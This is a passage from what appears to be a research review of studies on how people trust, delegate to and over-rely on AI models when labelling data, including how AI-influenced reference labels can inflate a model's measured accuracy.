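Two recent studies questioned people after they had used a working system. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a tool for systematic literature reviews, which gather and summarise the research on a question using a documented method. CoSLR drafts research questions, search terms, summaries and a report. It stops for the researcher to approve the search, the choice of papers and the final report.

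The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used the system for about 15 minutes in late 2025. They then rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two (34.9%) answered 4 or 5, another 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. The average of 3.02 was the lowest for any aspect of the system, compared with 3.78 for usability.

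Islam and colleagues take the 22 high ratings to mean that these people would accept the output unchecked. That reads a little too much into the answers, since people don't always act on their trust. Nobody in the study finished a real review, so nobody had to decide whether to check the output. With 63 participants, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 47%. The participants were also volunteers, recruited through a university portal, LinkedIn and email.

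People who trusted the unchecked output more also expected the system to save them more time (a correlation of 0.30). The participants had not done a review with the system, so Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers partly reflect a general liking for AI. Among researchers, 30% gave high trust ratings, compared with 43.5% of other participants, but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

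CoSLR leaves the researcher to label papers as relevant or irrelevant to a review, and the trust question was about the tool's writing. The other study, *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026), is closer to labelling. Its 18 participants tried AI4OSN, a tool for collecting and labelling posts from X. Each participant picked a topic, such as cricket or hurricanes, and labelled at least 25 posts by hand as related to it or not. They then wrote instructions for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both old models by 2026, looked at the AI's labels and changed their own where they wished.

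In interviews afterwards, six people expressed high trust in the AI's output, though one of them was unsure about using it for professional research. Seven expressed moderate trust and would use the output as a reference, but wanted to verify it first. Three had low trust and one had none.

Participants said they would trust the tool more if it was accurate and gave the same answer each time, if it explained its labels, or if experts had verified it. One said that a recommendation from someone they trusted would help. Before the session, 17 of the 18 had agreed that AI analysis tools should explain their conclusions. But in the survey by Lubars and Tan, people who cared more about understanding the AI's reasons were neither more nor less willing to delegate. Perhaps people want explanations whether or not they intend to delegate.

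### When stated trust and behaviour part ways

AI4OSN also recorded that, on average, participants changed only 16% of their own labels that conflicted with the AI's, and at the end they still disagreed with the AI on 52% of posts. With two possible labels, random labelling would produce about the same level of disagreement. Wang and colleagues had no reference labels, so the disagreement could be due to the model, the participants' short instructions or the participants' own labelling.

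One participant, who had collected posts about cars, was comfortable with AI labelling because there was "no need to do it manually". This person disagreed with the AI on 25 of 27 posts and changed none of their own labels. Another participant did not believe the AI's labels and planned to keep labelling by hand, but disagreed with it on only 10 of 29 posts.

The figures for the whole group show the same pattern. The six people with high trust changed an average of 9% of their conflicting labels, and the other twelve changed 20%. At the end, the six disagreed with the AI on 62% of posts and the others on 47%. Eighteen people are far too few to conclude that trust makes people more stubborn, and the interview answers also covered the AI's summaries, which participants liked better than its labels. But in this group, the interviews were a poor predictor of who would adopt the AI's labels.

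Participants also delegated some labelling by default, because the tool's analysis used the AI's label wherever there was no human one. They collected about 52 posts each and labelled about 29 by hand, so the AI's label alone could determine whether each of the other 23 or so entered the final summary. They rated their comfort with using the results in their own research at 3.67 out of 5.

### The people nobody has asked

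Professional annotators and dataset owners decide what to delegate as part of their jobs, but published interviews about what they would let a model label alone are hard to find. A later section covers interviews with annotators about their shrinking workloads, which deal with a different question. The nearest substitute is *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which summarises workshops with 54 knowledge workers in seven industries. The workers often expected AI to do menial work under human review, and worried about losing skills. Many of the Mechanical Turk workers in Lubars and Tan's survey had probably labelled data for pay, but the survey did not ask about that work.

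An annotator paid by the label may lose income when a model takes over, while the dataset's owner saves money. The model's errors don't necessarily harm either of them. If the telephone company's model files a stolen-phone report under "Troubleshooting", the customer has to wait. Islam and colleagues worry that, with CoSLR, later researchers will build on unverified summaries that look like a careful reviewer's work.

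Most surveys ask about tasks where a mistake would affect the person delegating, such as booking their own travel. People might delegate labelling more readily than those answers suggest, because the errors affect someone else. The 2019 survey gives this idea little support, since neither the harm a failure would do nor the need to hold someone accountable reliably predicted how much people would delegate. But its question about harm combined harm to the respondent with harm to other people, so the results could not show whether people delegate more readily when others bear the risk.

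## Experiments in which people choose whether to hand over the work

Experiments let researchers observe whether people hand over work and check whether that decision was a good one. Few such experiments use labelling. The others use quiz questions, images or short videos, and their results apply only partly to labelling.

### Settling labels in groups

When several people label the same message, they sometimes disagree. Two might choose "Network Complaints" and a third "Coverage Area Inquiry", and someone has to settle the conflict. Brachman and colleagues (2022), in *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution*, let 144 crowd workers settle groups of these conflicts using automation that followed either the majority of the human labellers or the AI.

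Automation raised the workers' accuracy per unit of time, but that measure can improve even when the labels get worse. Suppose a worker takes an hour to settle 100 conflicts by hand and gets 90 right. With automation, the worker settles the same 100 in half an hour and gets 85 right. Accuracy per hour nearly doubles, but the dataset has 15 errors instead of 10.

Workers used the automation about as much when it followed the AI as when it followed the human majority, so there is little sign that they especially distrusted machine labels. They may still have trusted one source more than the other, since saving effort was a reason to use either. Showing both sources may also have reduced inappropriate reliance, perhaps because workers could use disagreements between the majority and the AI to see which conflicts were worth reading.

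Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *AI-Assisted Human Labeling*, studied batch labelling, in which one action labels a whole group of items. They varied the quality of the AI among 156 participants. This helps distinguish people who judge the AI correctly from people who would accept anything, because both groups click "apply to all" when the AI is good, but only the second group does so when it is poor.

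### Delegating before seeing the answer

Someone who labels a batch has usually read a few of the messages in it, so clicking to label it mixes delegation with adoption. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded the two separately in a competitive question-answering game. Over 24 matches, 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents. The players made 387 decisions about whether to let an AI answer without seeing its output, and 1,440 about whether to adopt a suggestion they had seen.

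The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them 1.5% of the time. Both figures seem to concern suggestions the players had seen, so they are little help in judging how well the 387 delegation decisions turned out.

When a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was almost no help in telling which of them was right. The confidence scores that some labelling tools display beside each suggestion may therefore not help labellers when they disagree with the suggestion, which is when they need the score.

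Gor and colleagues also found that under-reliance rose to 60.7% when an AI suggestion agreed with a player's wrong first answer. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Presumably a correct suggestion was also available, and the player ignored it after seeing that the wrong one matched their answer. If so, a labelling tool that shows suggestions from two models could reinforce a labeller's mistake whenever one of the models makes the same mistake.

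These players were experts who wanted to win, and each question had a definite answer. A crowd worker with two cents at stake has less reason to think about each suggestion, so the low error rates are probably close to a best case for labelling.

Biswas and colleagues also had people choose whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer. Each of the 240 participants got ten questions in each of three tasks, and either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct one and their own if they had given one. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the image questions. Participants could earn a performance bonus of up to £3.

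The results also show that self-confidence matters when beliefs about the AI are held constant, a point on which the paper contradicts itself. The odds that a person delegated the next question were about 21% higher when their estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in themselves was ten points higher.

A person who felt ten points surer of both themselves and the AI would therefore delegate about as often as before, as Lee and Moray's work on factory controllers would predict. The coefficient for beliefs about the AI was larger than the one for self-confidence (1.92 against 1.54), but both estimates are uncertain enough that the two could well be equal. Biswas and colleagues nonetheless call beliefs about the AI the dominant driver.

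It is harder to tell whether people delegated more when the AI was more accurate. They delegated grammar less than the other two tasks, which was sensible because the grammar questions had only two possible answers, so an AI that was right 30% of the time did worse than random guessing. But every participant had the 30% accurate AI for grammar and the 90% accurate AI for images, so they may have kept the grammar questions because, as American adults, they felt able to judge an English sentence, regardless of the AI's accuracy.

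### How slowly people change their minds

The practical effect of updating at half the speed of Bayes' rule, as these participants did, can be much larger than "half" suggests.

Take a labeller who thinks a model is right 50% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten labels and found five correct. After n more labels, all correct, Bayes' rule puts her estimate at (5 + n)/(10 + n). It passes 70% after seven labels. If she moves only half as far from her starting point as the rule says, she reaches 70% when the rule's own estimate reaches 90%, and that takes 40 labels. So a person who plans to hand over at 70% might wait nearly six times as long as the evidence requires. (This assumes that she keeps updating at half speed, and the experiment had only ten questions per task.)

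A labeller who is slow to update their opinion of the system will also be slow to take the work back if a model that used to be good starts to fail on messages about a new tariff.

People's initial estimate of the AI's accuracy also matters, and it varies with their general tendency to trust automation. Participants rated that tendency on a five-point scale before the experiment, and each extra point was associated with an initial estimate about eight points higher. Two labellers who differ by two points on the scale would start about 17 points apart in their estimates for the same model, and might hand over the work at very different times. People who knew more about AI also started with higher estimates, but Biswas and colleagues found no reliable link between that knowledge and how much people delegated.

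The biggest difference between this experiment and a labelling project is that participants learned the right answer after every question, including those they had delegated. Labellers don't get this feedback, so they would probably learn even more slowly how accurate a model is.

### Trusting a system and still checking it

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 participants, mostly computing students in Milan, about trust and then about delegation. Each participant watched seven short videos of people doing everyday things and answered a question about the order of events, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They then inspected an answer presented as an AI's and rated their trust from 0 to 4. Finally, they said whether they would use the AI to summarise a similar video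 and, if so, whether they would check the output themselves.

| Trust rating | Trials | Reject the AI | Use it and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Hardly anyone wanted to delegate fully without high trust, and even at the top trust rating, participants mostly chose to check. Across all 392 trials, they chose to check in 59% and to delegate fully in 12%.

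Trust still strongly predicted what the same person would choose from one video to the next. When someone's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a more hands-off option were about 15 times higher. For example, a person with a 10% chance of delegating fully at their usual level of trust would have a 62% chance one point above it. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 31 times, but even 7 times would be a large effect.

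The participants were only describing what they would do with a future video, and their choice had no effect on the next trial. Their answers are therefore closer to the stated preferences in the previous section than to a record of behaviour, although they came just after people had looked at an AI's output. Promising to check also takes no effort. Checking 4,000 labels at 18 seconds each would take 20 hours, and some of the people who chose "use it and check" would surely not do it.

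Willingness to delegate rose during the session, but trust did not. After adjustment for trust, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each successive video, or about 3.3-fold from the first video to the seventh. People might have been getting used to the AI or getting tired, and either could happen to labellers too. If so, a project that monitored only its labellers' trust would miss the increase in delegation.

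The evidence for this is weak. Chiatti and colleagues treat it as exploratory, and the plausible range for the rise is 2% to 45% per video. The first 31 participants all saw the videos in the same order, so the later videos might have suited the AI better. Adjusting for the individual videos barely changed the estimate, but the result was then only just statistically significant.

Half of the participants also saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions behind each answer, and 16 of these 28 people changed something in it. Those who saw the diagram were more inclined to delegate, but the groups were too small and uneven to estimate the difference. Their choices matched their trust no better than the other participants' choices did. A labelling tool that shows the model's reasoning might encourage people to hand over more work without helping them decide when they should.

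Chiatti and colleagues propose that future studies record "delegation traces" instead of asking people what they intend. A trace would show how much of a task somebody handed over, what they checked afterwards and whether they took control back after a mistake. They haven't yet built a system that does this. Labelling would be a good task to try this on, because a tool can easily log who set, opened and changed each label. For the telephone company, the log could show that somebody delegated 6,000 messages, later opened 50, found four wrong and did nothing about the rest.

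### Correcting a model's mistakes

Before a handover, labellers often spend weeks correcting a model's suggestions. Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a face detector trusted it less than people who did not, in every version of their experiment. The researchers had expected corrections to raise trust if the detector then improved.

Participants noticed when accuracy improved. Those who saw it rise from 70% to 90% rated the change more favourably than those who saw constant accuracy, whether or not they had made corrections. But Honeycutt and colleagues found no reliable effect of the trend on trust. They suggest that the effort of correcting an error makes it easier to remember, while correct results pass quickly and are less memorable.

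Another possible explanation is that the people who redrew boxes judged the system more harshly because they expected more from it. They had heard that it would learn from their work, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The experiment changed effort and expectations together, so it can't show which lowered trust.

The effect was also modest. Whether people made corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in how far off their accuracy estimates were. Participants had to correct every error, and people who can choose which errors to fix might react differently.

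Honeycutt and colleagues did not let participants hand over the task, so the fall in trust doesn't show that they would have delegated less. By contrast, an earlier study they cite, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), found that people are more likely to use an imperfect algorithm when they can modify its output. The two findings are compatible, because letting labellers correct a model might lower their opinion of it and still make them more willing to work with it.

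### Steering a model without reference labels

A person can hand over labelling to a large language model from the start. The person writes instructions, the model labels some items, and the person looks at the results and rewrites the instructions until they seem good enough. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested whether this works when the person has no reference labels to measure progress.

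The 20 participants were nearly all graduate students. Most used language models every day, but only five had used one to label data. They wrote instructions for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o to rate tweets about COVID from very negative to very positive, aiming to match their own judgement of each tweet. Everyone revised the instructions at least four times, and looked at the labels for either ten or 50 tweets each time. Afterwards, they labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of the instructions against those labels.

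Average accuracy was 54.2% with the first instructions and 55.3% after four revisions. Nine people's instructions got better, ten people's got worse and one person's stayed the same. On a second measure, which penalises large errors more than small ones, the average got slightly worse.

On seven-point scales, participants rated their satisfaction with the system's performance at 6.35 and its help in improving their prompts at 6.40. However, the method had not been shown to improve prompts, and the participants had no way to find that out. If people rely on their sense of progress to decide when to let a model label the rest, they may hand over the work even though their prompts have not improved.

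The individual results are noisy because, with 50 tweets, each tweet changes the score by two percentage points, so some of the "improvements" and "declines" will be due to chance. The participants also made their reference labels after looking at GPT-4o's labels for an hour or more, which may have biased them towards the model's answers and inflated its measured accuracy. Neither problem explains the lack of overall improvement, since real progress should still have raised the average.

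Six of ten people who saw 50 tweets a round ended with better instructions than they started with, compared with three of ten who saw ten tweets. Those who saw ten were more satisfied, though that difference could be due to chance. They also changed their rules less, perhaps because a small sample contains too few mistakes to make people doubt the instructions.

The model's explanations seemed to do harm. Only two of the eight people who read them ended with better instructions, compared with seven of the 12 who did not. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, because the people with explanations happened to start with higher accuracy (59% against 51%), and scores that start high by luck tend to fall. The comparison is also no longer fully random, because two of the 12 were originally in the explanation group but chose not to read the explanations.

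The final hand-made labels may be better evidence of the model's influence. People who had read explanations agreed with each other more than the others did (0.33 compared with 0.19, where 0 is chance). He and colleagues conclude that the explanations drew people towards the model's way of labelling when they were supposed to be teaching it their own.

In the pilot study, the researchers first tried a task in which people labelled parts of academic abstracts as background, purpose, findings and so on. The pilot participant agreed with nearly every label and suggested no changes, possibly because the text was too specialised to judge, so the researchers switched to tweets. One participant is too few to draw a conclusion from, but this is how over-reliance would look on items that the labeller doesn't understand.

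Rewriting the prompts automatically didn't solve the problem either. He and colleagues ran the participants' prompts through DSPy, a program that rewrites prompts to score better on labelled examples, but with about ten examples from each person it brought no consistent gain. They recommend labelling 50 to 100 items by hand before starting. To keep people from settling on their ideas too early, a tool could hide those labels and show only how accurately the model reproduces them.

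### Whether trust causes delegation

Trust can influence a handover only if somebody has a choice. Hemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a setup in which the AI selects the items the person gets. A confidence threshold does much the same in a labelling project. The labeller's trust then has little effect on how much work the model does, and what matters is how much the person who set up the system trusts it.

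When people can choose whether to delegate, those who believe more in the AI delegate more. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the belief came before the choice, so the choice can't have produced the belief. Chiatti and colleagues compared the same person at different moments, so their result can't be due to some people liking AI more than others. Both experiments improve on the surveys, where a general fondness for AI could explain much of the correlation.

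But neither experiment varied trust independently of other factors. Seeing the AI answer a question about an easy video well may lead someone both to rate their trust higher and to delegate. Honeycutt and colleagues randomly assigned people to a condition that lowered trust, but didn't measure delegation. Brachman and colleagues varied the source of the automated labels, but people's use of automation barely changed.

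A better test would give two groups of labellers the same model and the same suggestions, but truthfully tell only the first group that the model had done well on a similar job. Both groups would then decide how many of the remaining messages to hand over. If the first group trusted the model more and handed over more, neither the model's accuracy nor the effort of using it could explain the difference. Until somebody runs this test on labelling, it is reasonable to think that trust contributes to delegation, but unclear how much it contributes compared with saving time.

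### What one session can't show

Participants in the face-detection experiment worked for about 14 minutes, and those in the video experiment were told to expect about 15. The sessions with GPT-4o lasted one and a half to two hours. A labelling project can last for months, and the experiments support conflicting predictions about how delegation would change over that time. Weeks of correcting errors might make people trust the model less. If they revise their opinion of it slowly, they would stay close to their first impression. The rise in delegation from video to video suggests that they would hand over more and more of the work, regardless of what they thought of the model.

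None of these effects can simply be extrapolated. If the odds of a more hands-off choice rose by 22% with every item, they would be over 400 million times higher after 100 items. The rise must level off somewhere, but seven videos are too few to show where. The same caution applies to the labeller who needed 40 correct labels instead of seven, since she might speed up once she knew the model, or might stop counting.

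A short session can't include some of the most important events in a long project. The provider may replace the model halfway through, a manager may cut the time allowed for checking, or a customer may complain about a stolen-phone report that nobody read. He and colleagues say that a study over months or years might give different results. Such a study would need to track the share of labels that people hand over and use regular blind audits to measure how many of those labels are wrong.

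## Experiments in which people review the model's labels

People who review every label can still rely on the model too much. In the review experiments, they left about 10% to 70% of the model's wrong labels unchanged, depending on the model, the task and the kind of mistake.

### How often workers copied a wrong suggestion

Desmond and colleagues split their 54 crowd workers into three groups. Nineteen labelled the customer messages unaided, 18 saw suggestions from the weaker model (44% accurate) and 17 saw suggestions from the stronger one (59%). Everyone practised on 21 typical messages with feedback, then labelled 79 more without it. The unaided workers got 72% right, compared with 79% for those with the weaker model and 78% for those with the stronger one. The gain was statistically significant with the weaker model and just short of significance with the stronger one.

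Desmond and colleagues conclude that their participants "did not over-rely" on the assistant. They rightly note that nobody could have reached these scores by copying, since always taking the top suggestion would have scored 44% or 59%. They also point out that workers agreed with the weaker model on 45% of messages and with the stronger one on 64%, close to how often each model was right. But those figures combine right and wrong suggestions. When the top suggestion was wrong, workers still chose it in 11% of cases with the weaker model and 26% with the stronger one.

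The published averages can be combined to show roughly where the errors came from:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Top suggestion right | 44% of messages | 59% of messages |
| Workers chose it when it was right | about 88% | about 90% |
| Workers chose it when it was wrong | 11% | 26% |
| Workers found the right label when it was wrong | about 72% | about 60% |
| Share of workers' errors that matched the model's | about 30% | about 50% |

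Workers let through more of the better model's mistakes, so the final labels were no better. Two datasets with nearly the same accuracy also contained different kinds of errors. With the better model, about half of the remaining errors came from the model itself, and a new model trained on those labels would learn them.

Desmond and colleagues suggest that trust explains the gap between 11% and 26%. The weaker model often gave high confidence to labels that were plainly wrong, which may have made workers more cautious, while the stronger model was right more often and had lower confidence. However, the two groups rated the accuracy and helpfulness of the suggestions similarly. With 35 people, the study could have missed a real difference in trust, but it provides no direct evidence of one.

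Another explanation is that the models were wrong on different messages. The weaker model made about 44 mistakes and the stronger one about 32. The stronger model had learned from ten times as many examples, so the messages it still got wrong were probably harder, and workers might have made the same mistakes on their own.

If the stronger model's 32 mistakes were all on messages that the weaker model also got wrong, and workers accepted none of the weaker model's other 12 wrong labels, they would have accepted the weaker model's label on about 15% of the 32 hard messages. That is well short of 26%, so even then harder messages would explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from the labels themselves, because the two models might give different wrong labels to the same message. For example, "Coverage Area Inquiry" is an easier mistake to accept for the commuter's complaint than "Recharge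 SIM".

Desmond and colleagues don't report how often the 19 unaided workers chose the stronger model's wrong labels, which would help to settle the matter.

### The effort of correcting

Rejecting a suggestion usually takes more work than accepting it. In the IBM study, workers who found the right label among the five on screen took about eight seconds a message, and those who opened the full list took about 16. Workers without suggestions took nine seconds. The design caused part of the extra time, because the full list was sorted by the model's confidence and several workers complained that they couldn't find anything in it. Overall, the suggestions saved only 3% to 6% of the time.

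Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort directly. They had 2,784 crowd workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a figure "according to the AI", such as 533 tonnes for the company's 2020 emissions in one category. The worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the AI's supposed suggestions themselves to control which ones were wrong, and modelled the mistakes on those of a real language model.

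The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and the others saw three right ones. Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of them wrong, and only these seven counted towards the results.

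People who had to type in a figure marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the size of the effect from an earlier version of the analysis. Among workers who had no bonus and saw good early suggestions from the "AI", the odds of marking a suggestion as incorrect were about 14% lower for those who had to type in a figure. A worker who would otherwise mark 52% of suggestions as incorrect would mark 48%.

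The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* describes this as a loss of engagement that made people accept more errors, but the labels didn't get worse. Accuracy was 68% when people had to type in a correction and 66% when they didn't, and the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for who the workers were and how long they took. The clearest change was that the odds of rejecting a correct figure fell by about 21%. In the dissertation's regression, the increase in wrong figures accepted was not statistically significant.

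Perhaps having to find the right figure made people check the table again, and some then saw that the suggestion was right. Workers in this group did spend longer on the task. If that is the explanation, requiring a little effort can be useful in a project where most of the model's labels are right, because reviewers there have many more chances to change a correct label than to fix a wrong one. Applying this to a tool like IBM's would be risky, because a correction there can double the time a message takes.

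### Pay, first impressions and attitudes

The bonus had no reliable effect on any measure of performance, but it was a weak incentive. A worker with an average chance of reaching the top tenth could expect to earn 7.5p from it, less than 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues also suggest that workers were already doing their best and that the task was hard. The result leaves open whether people would review better if every missed error cost them money.

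The three opening suggestions made no difference either. This is surprising, given Lee and See's finding that early failures lower trust in automation even after it improves. Three examples may be too few to form an impression, and a worker who doesn't notice that the first three figures are wrong has no reason to become suspicious.

Participants' accuracy did vary with their attitudes to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. According to the dissertation, people with more favourable views than the median had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure, and 11% lower odds of judging any given figure correctly, than people with less favourable views.

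The effect is modest in percentage terms, and whether it makes sceptics better reviewers depends on how often the model is wrong. If a sceptic accepts a third of the wrong suggestions and rejects a third of the right ones, which is close to the averages in this experiment, someone with a more favourable view of AI would accept about 41% of the wrong suggestions and reject about 31% of the right ones. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic would be about three percentage points more accurate. If the model were wrong on only 5% of items, the sceptic would be about two points less accurate. They would be equally accurate if the model were wrong about a quarter of the time.

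A telephone company might therefore want its sceptical reviewers to check only the messages on which the model is least certain.

Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but the regression table in the dissertation doesn't support this. The odds of accepting a wrong figure were 1.7 to 1.9 times as high for the fastest quarter of workers as for slower workers. That difference was bigger than the one for attitudes, and one of the differences between ethnic groups was bigger still. The published version divides the attitude scores differently, which could change the ranking. The researchers also did not assign people their attitudes, so sceptics may simply have been more careful people.

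### What the reviewer has to know

The kind of mistake affected how often workers caught it far more than anything the researchers varied. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

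Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct figure. Recognising that the suggestion for a BlackBerry table was right required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

These percentages come from a handful of tables, so some of the differences may be due to which tables were used. Beck and colleagues also had no group that extracted the figures unaided. Some of the 69% who accepted the rule-breaking figure might therefore have made the same mistake without the suggestion, but they would be of little use as a check on the model either way.

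Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 clinicians who marked medical concepts, such as procedures, in clinical notes and matched each one to a term in a large standard list. In one version of the tool, the model recommended terms for each concept the clinician marked. In another, the model filled in the annotations before the clinician opened the note.

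The clinicians generally learned when to rely on the tool and when to use their own judgement. But when the annotations were already filled in, they accepted passages that should not have been marked, and they added fewer annotations of their own.

The missing annotations are more worrying. A clinician can reject a wrong annotation by looking at it, but to find one that the model missed, she has to read the whole note as if it had no annotations. Her medical knowledge helps only if she does that reading, and much of the appeal of a pre-filled note is avoiding it. The share of wrong suggestions that people accept doesn't measure this problem. For example, if a customer reports a stolen phone and also asks about a price plan, and the model labels only the question about the plan, a reviewer can approve every suggestion and still leave the theft unlabelled.

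### When there is no single right answer

Many labels, unlike emissions figures, depend on interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to identify themes in recorded community conversations. Their main material was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID, with 20 possible labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Basing decisions on data". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

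Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text under the excerpt, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted on the form. All workers were free to choose their own labels. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston, and collected over 7,000 annotations in total.

Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds an excerpt) than without them (54 seconds). The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for all of the extra time. In the New York experiments, assisted workers felt more confident in their answers than unaided workers did and thought they understood the task better. They failed comprehension checks about as often, though the checks were so easy that they could reveal only serious misunderstanding.

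The majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on how these were displayed. Workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew that an AI had made them. Highlighting the labels in advance increased unanimity the most, with all five workers agreeing on 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% when unaided.

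Majority voting probably made the change look larger than the effect on any one person. If each of five people has a 40% chance of picking a certain label, at least three of them will pick it about 32% of the time. If they all see the same suggestion and it raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will pick that label about 84% of the time.

The suggestions could also change what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Without them, "Basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts and was the least common of the three personal motives for vaccination on the list. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, it applied to 19 and tied for second. It isn't clear which count is better, because GPT-4 may have suggested the label where it didn't fit, or the unaided workers may have overlooked a label they would have agreed with if someone had pointed it out.

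### A video experiment with a smaller shift

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, found that people moved much less towards the model's labels on another ambiguous task. Eighteen university volunteers watched surveillance-style videos, marked when each event began and ended, named it, and said whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five others with a model's segments and labels already in place, for a total of 180 sessions.

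With the model's help, the average time fell by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146 (the plausible range is 12% to 33%). Thirteen of the 18 volunteers were faster. The volunteers left 24% of the model's segments unchanged, moved the start or end of 65%, and changed the label of half. They agreed with each other more when they had help, scoring 0.67 rather than 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

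Most of that extra agreement seems to concern timing. The end times people chose for the same event typically varied by 1.2 seconds with the model's help and 2.1 seconds without it, while the variety of labels hardly changed. This looks like a good outcome, because few users of a dataset would need a record of how people differed by a second over when a scuffle ended.

Gutiérrez and colleagues also compared each person's work with a consensus of everyone who labelled the same video. Assisted and unassisted work matched the consensus about equally well (0.64 and 0.63), and they report no large shift away from human judgement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the consensus included the assisted work. Six people labelled each video, on average three of them with the model's help. If the model influenced those three, it would have influenced the consensus too, and their work would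 still match it. A consensus of only the unassisted annotators would be a fairer standard, but it would be noisy with about three people per video.

The volunteers split, merged, moved and renamed the model's segments, but never deleted any. This could mean that they judged independently and every segment contained something worth marking. It could also be anchoring, if they accepted that the places the model had marked were worth labelling and corrected only the details. The model's frequent mistakes may also have kept them alert. Someone who has to rename every second segment will soon stop trusting the names, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a model that was usually right.

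### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

Reviewed labels often end up in the test sets used to score models. To measure how much this can distort the scores, Schroeder and colleagues evaluated GPT-4's labels with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority of workers who labelled unaided, and 0.79 against the majority of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was measured against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

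GPT-4's labels were the same in both tests, but its score on "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20, which is too low for most purposes, to 0.76.

The lower score may understate how well GPT-4 does the task. The unaided workers were not experts, and in a trial run their agreement with each other was only low or moderate. If they were careless, a model could score badly against them even when its labels were right. But the higher score isn't evidence that GPT-4 is good at the task, since much of it comes from people having accepted GPT-4's answers. Agreement at a checkpoint has the same problem, because it rises when reviewers accept a larger share of the wrong suggestions.

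The problem is worse when a project uses the test set to choose between models. Suppose model A is right on 80% of messages, and reviewers check its labels to produce the reference labels, fixing half of the errors and adding none. Ten per cent of the reference labels are then wrong, and all of them match A's mistakes, so A scores 90%. Model B is right on 85% of messages, and its mistakes are independent of A's. It loses points both when it is wrong and when it is right but the reference label repeats A's mistake, so it scores about 77%. The project would therefore choose A, the worse model, even though people had checked every label in the test set.

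Using a third model's suggestions would help only if that model made different mistakes from both candidates. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels in Schroeder and colleagues' study, well above what either model scored against labels from unaided people. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also found that language models agreed more with each other than with manual annotations. A test set influenced by one language model may therefore inflate other models' scores too, though probably by less.

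The same effect makes agreement between annotators weaker evidence that labels are reliable, though many projects report it as proof. In the New York experiment, showing everyone the same suggestions would have made the labels look much more reliable, whether or not they were better. *Bias in the Loop* makes this point about earlier studies, some of which concluded that pre-annotation was safe because annotators who had seen the same pre-annotations agreed.

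### Why the results differ

The difference in time saved is the easiest to explain. Marking the start and end of an event in a video is slow, and a suggestion removes much of that work. Choosing a theme for an excerpt takes only a click or two after reading it, and people still have to read the excerpt when the model suggests a theme. If a tool saves a lot of time on a task that is mostly reading, people are probably reading less.

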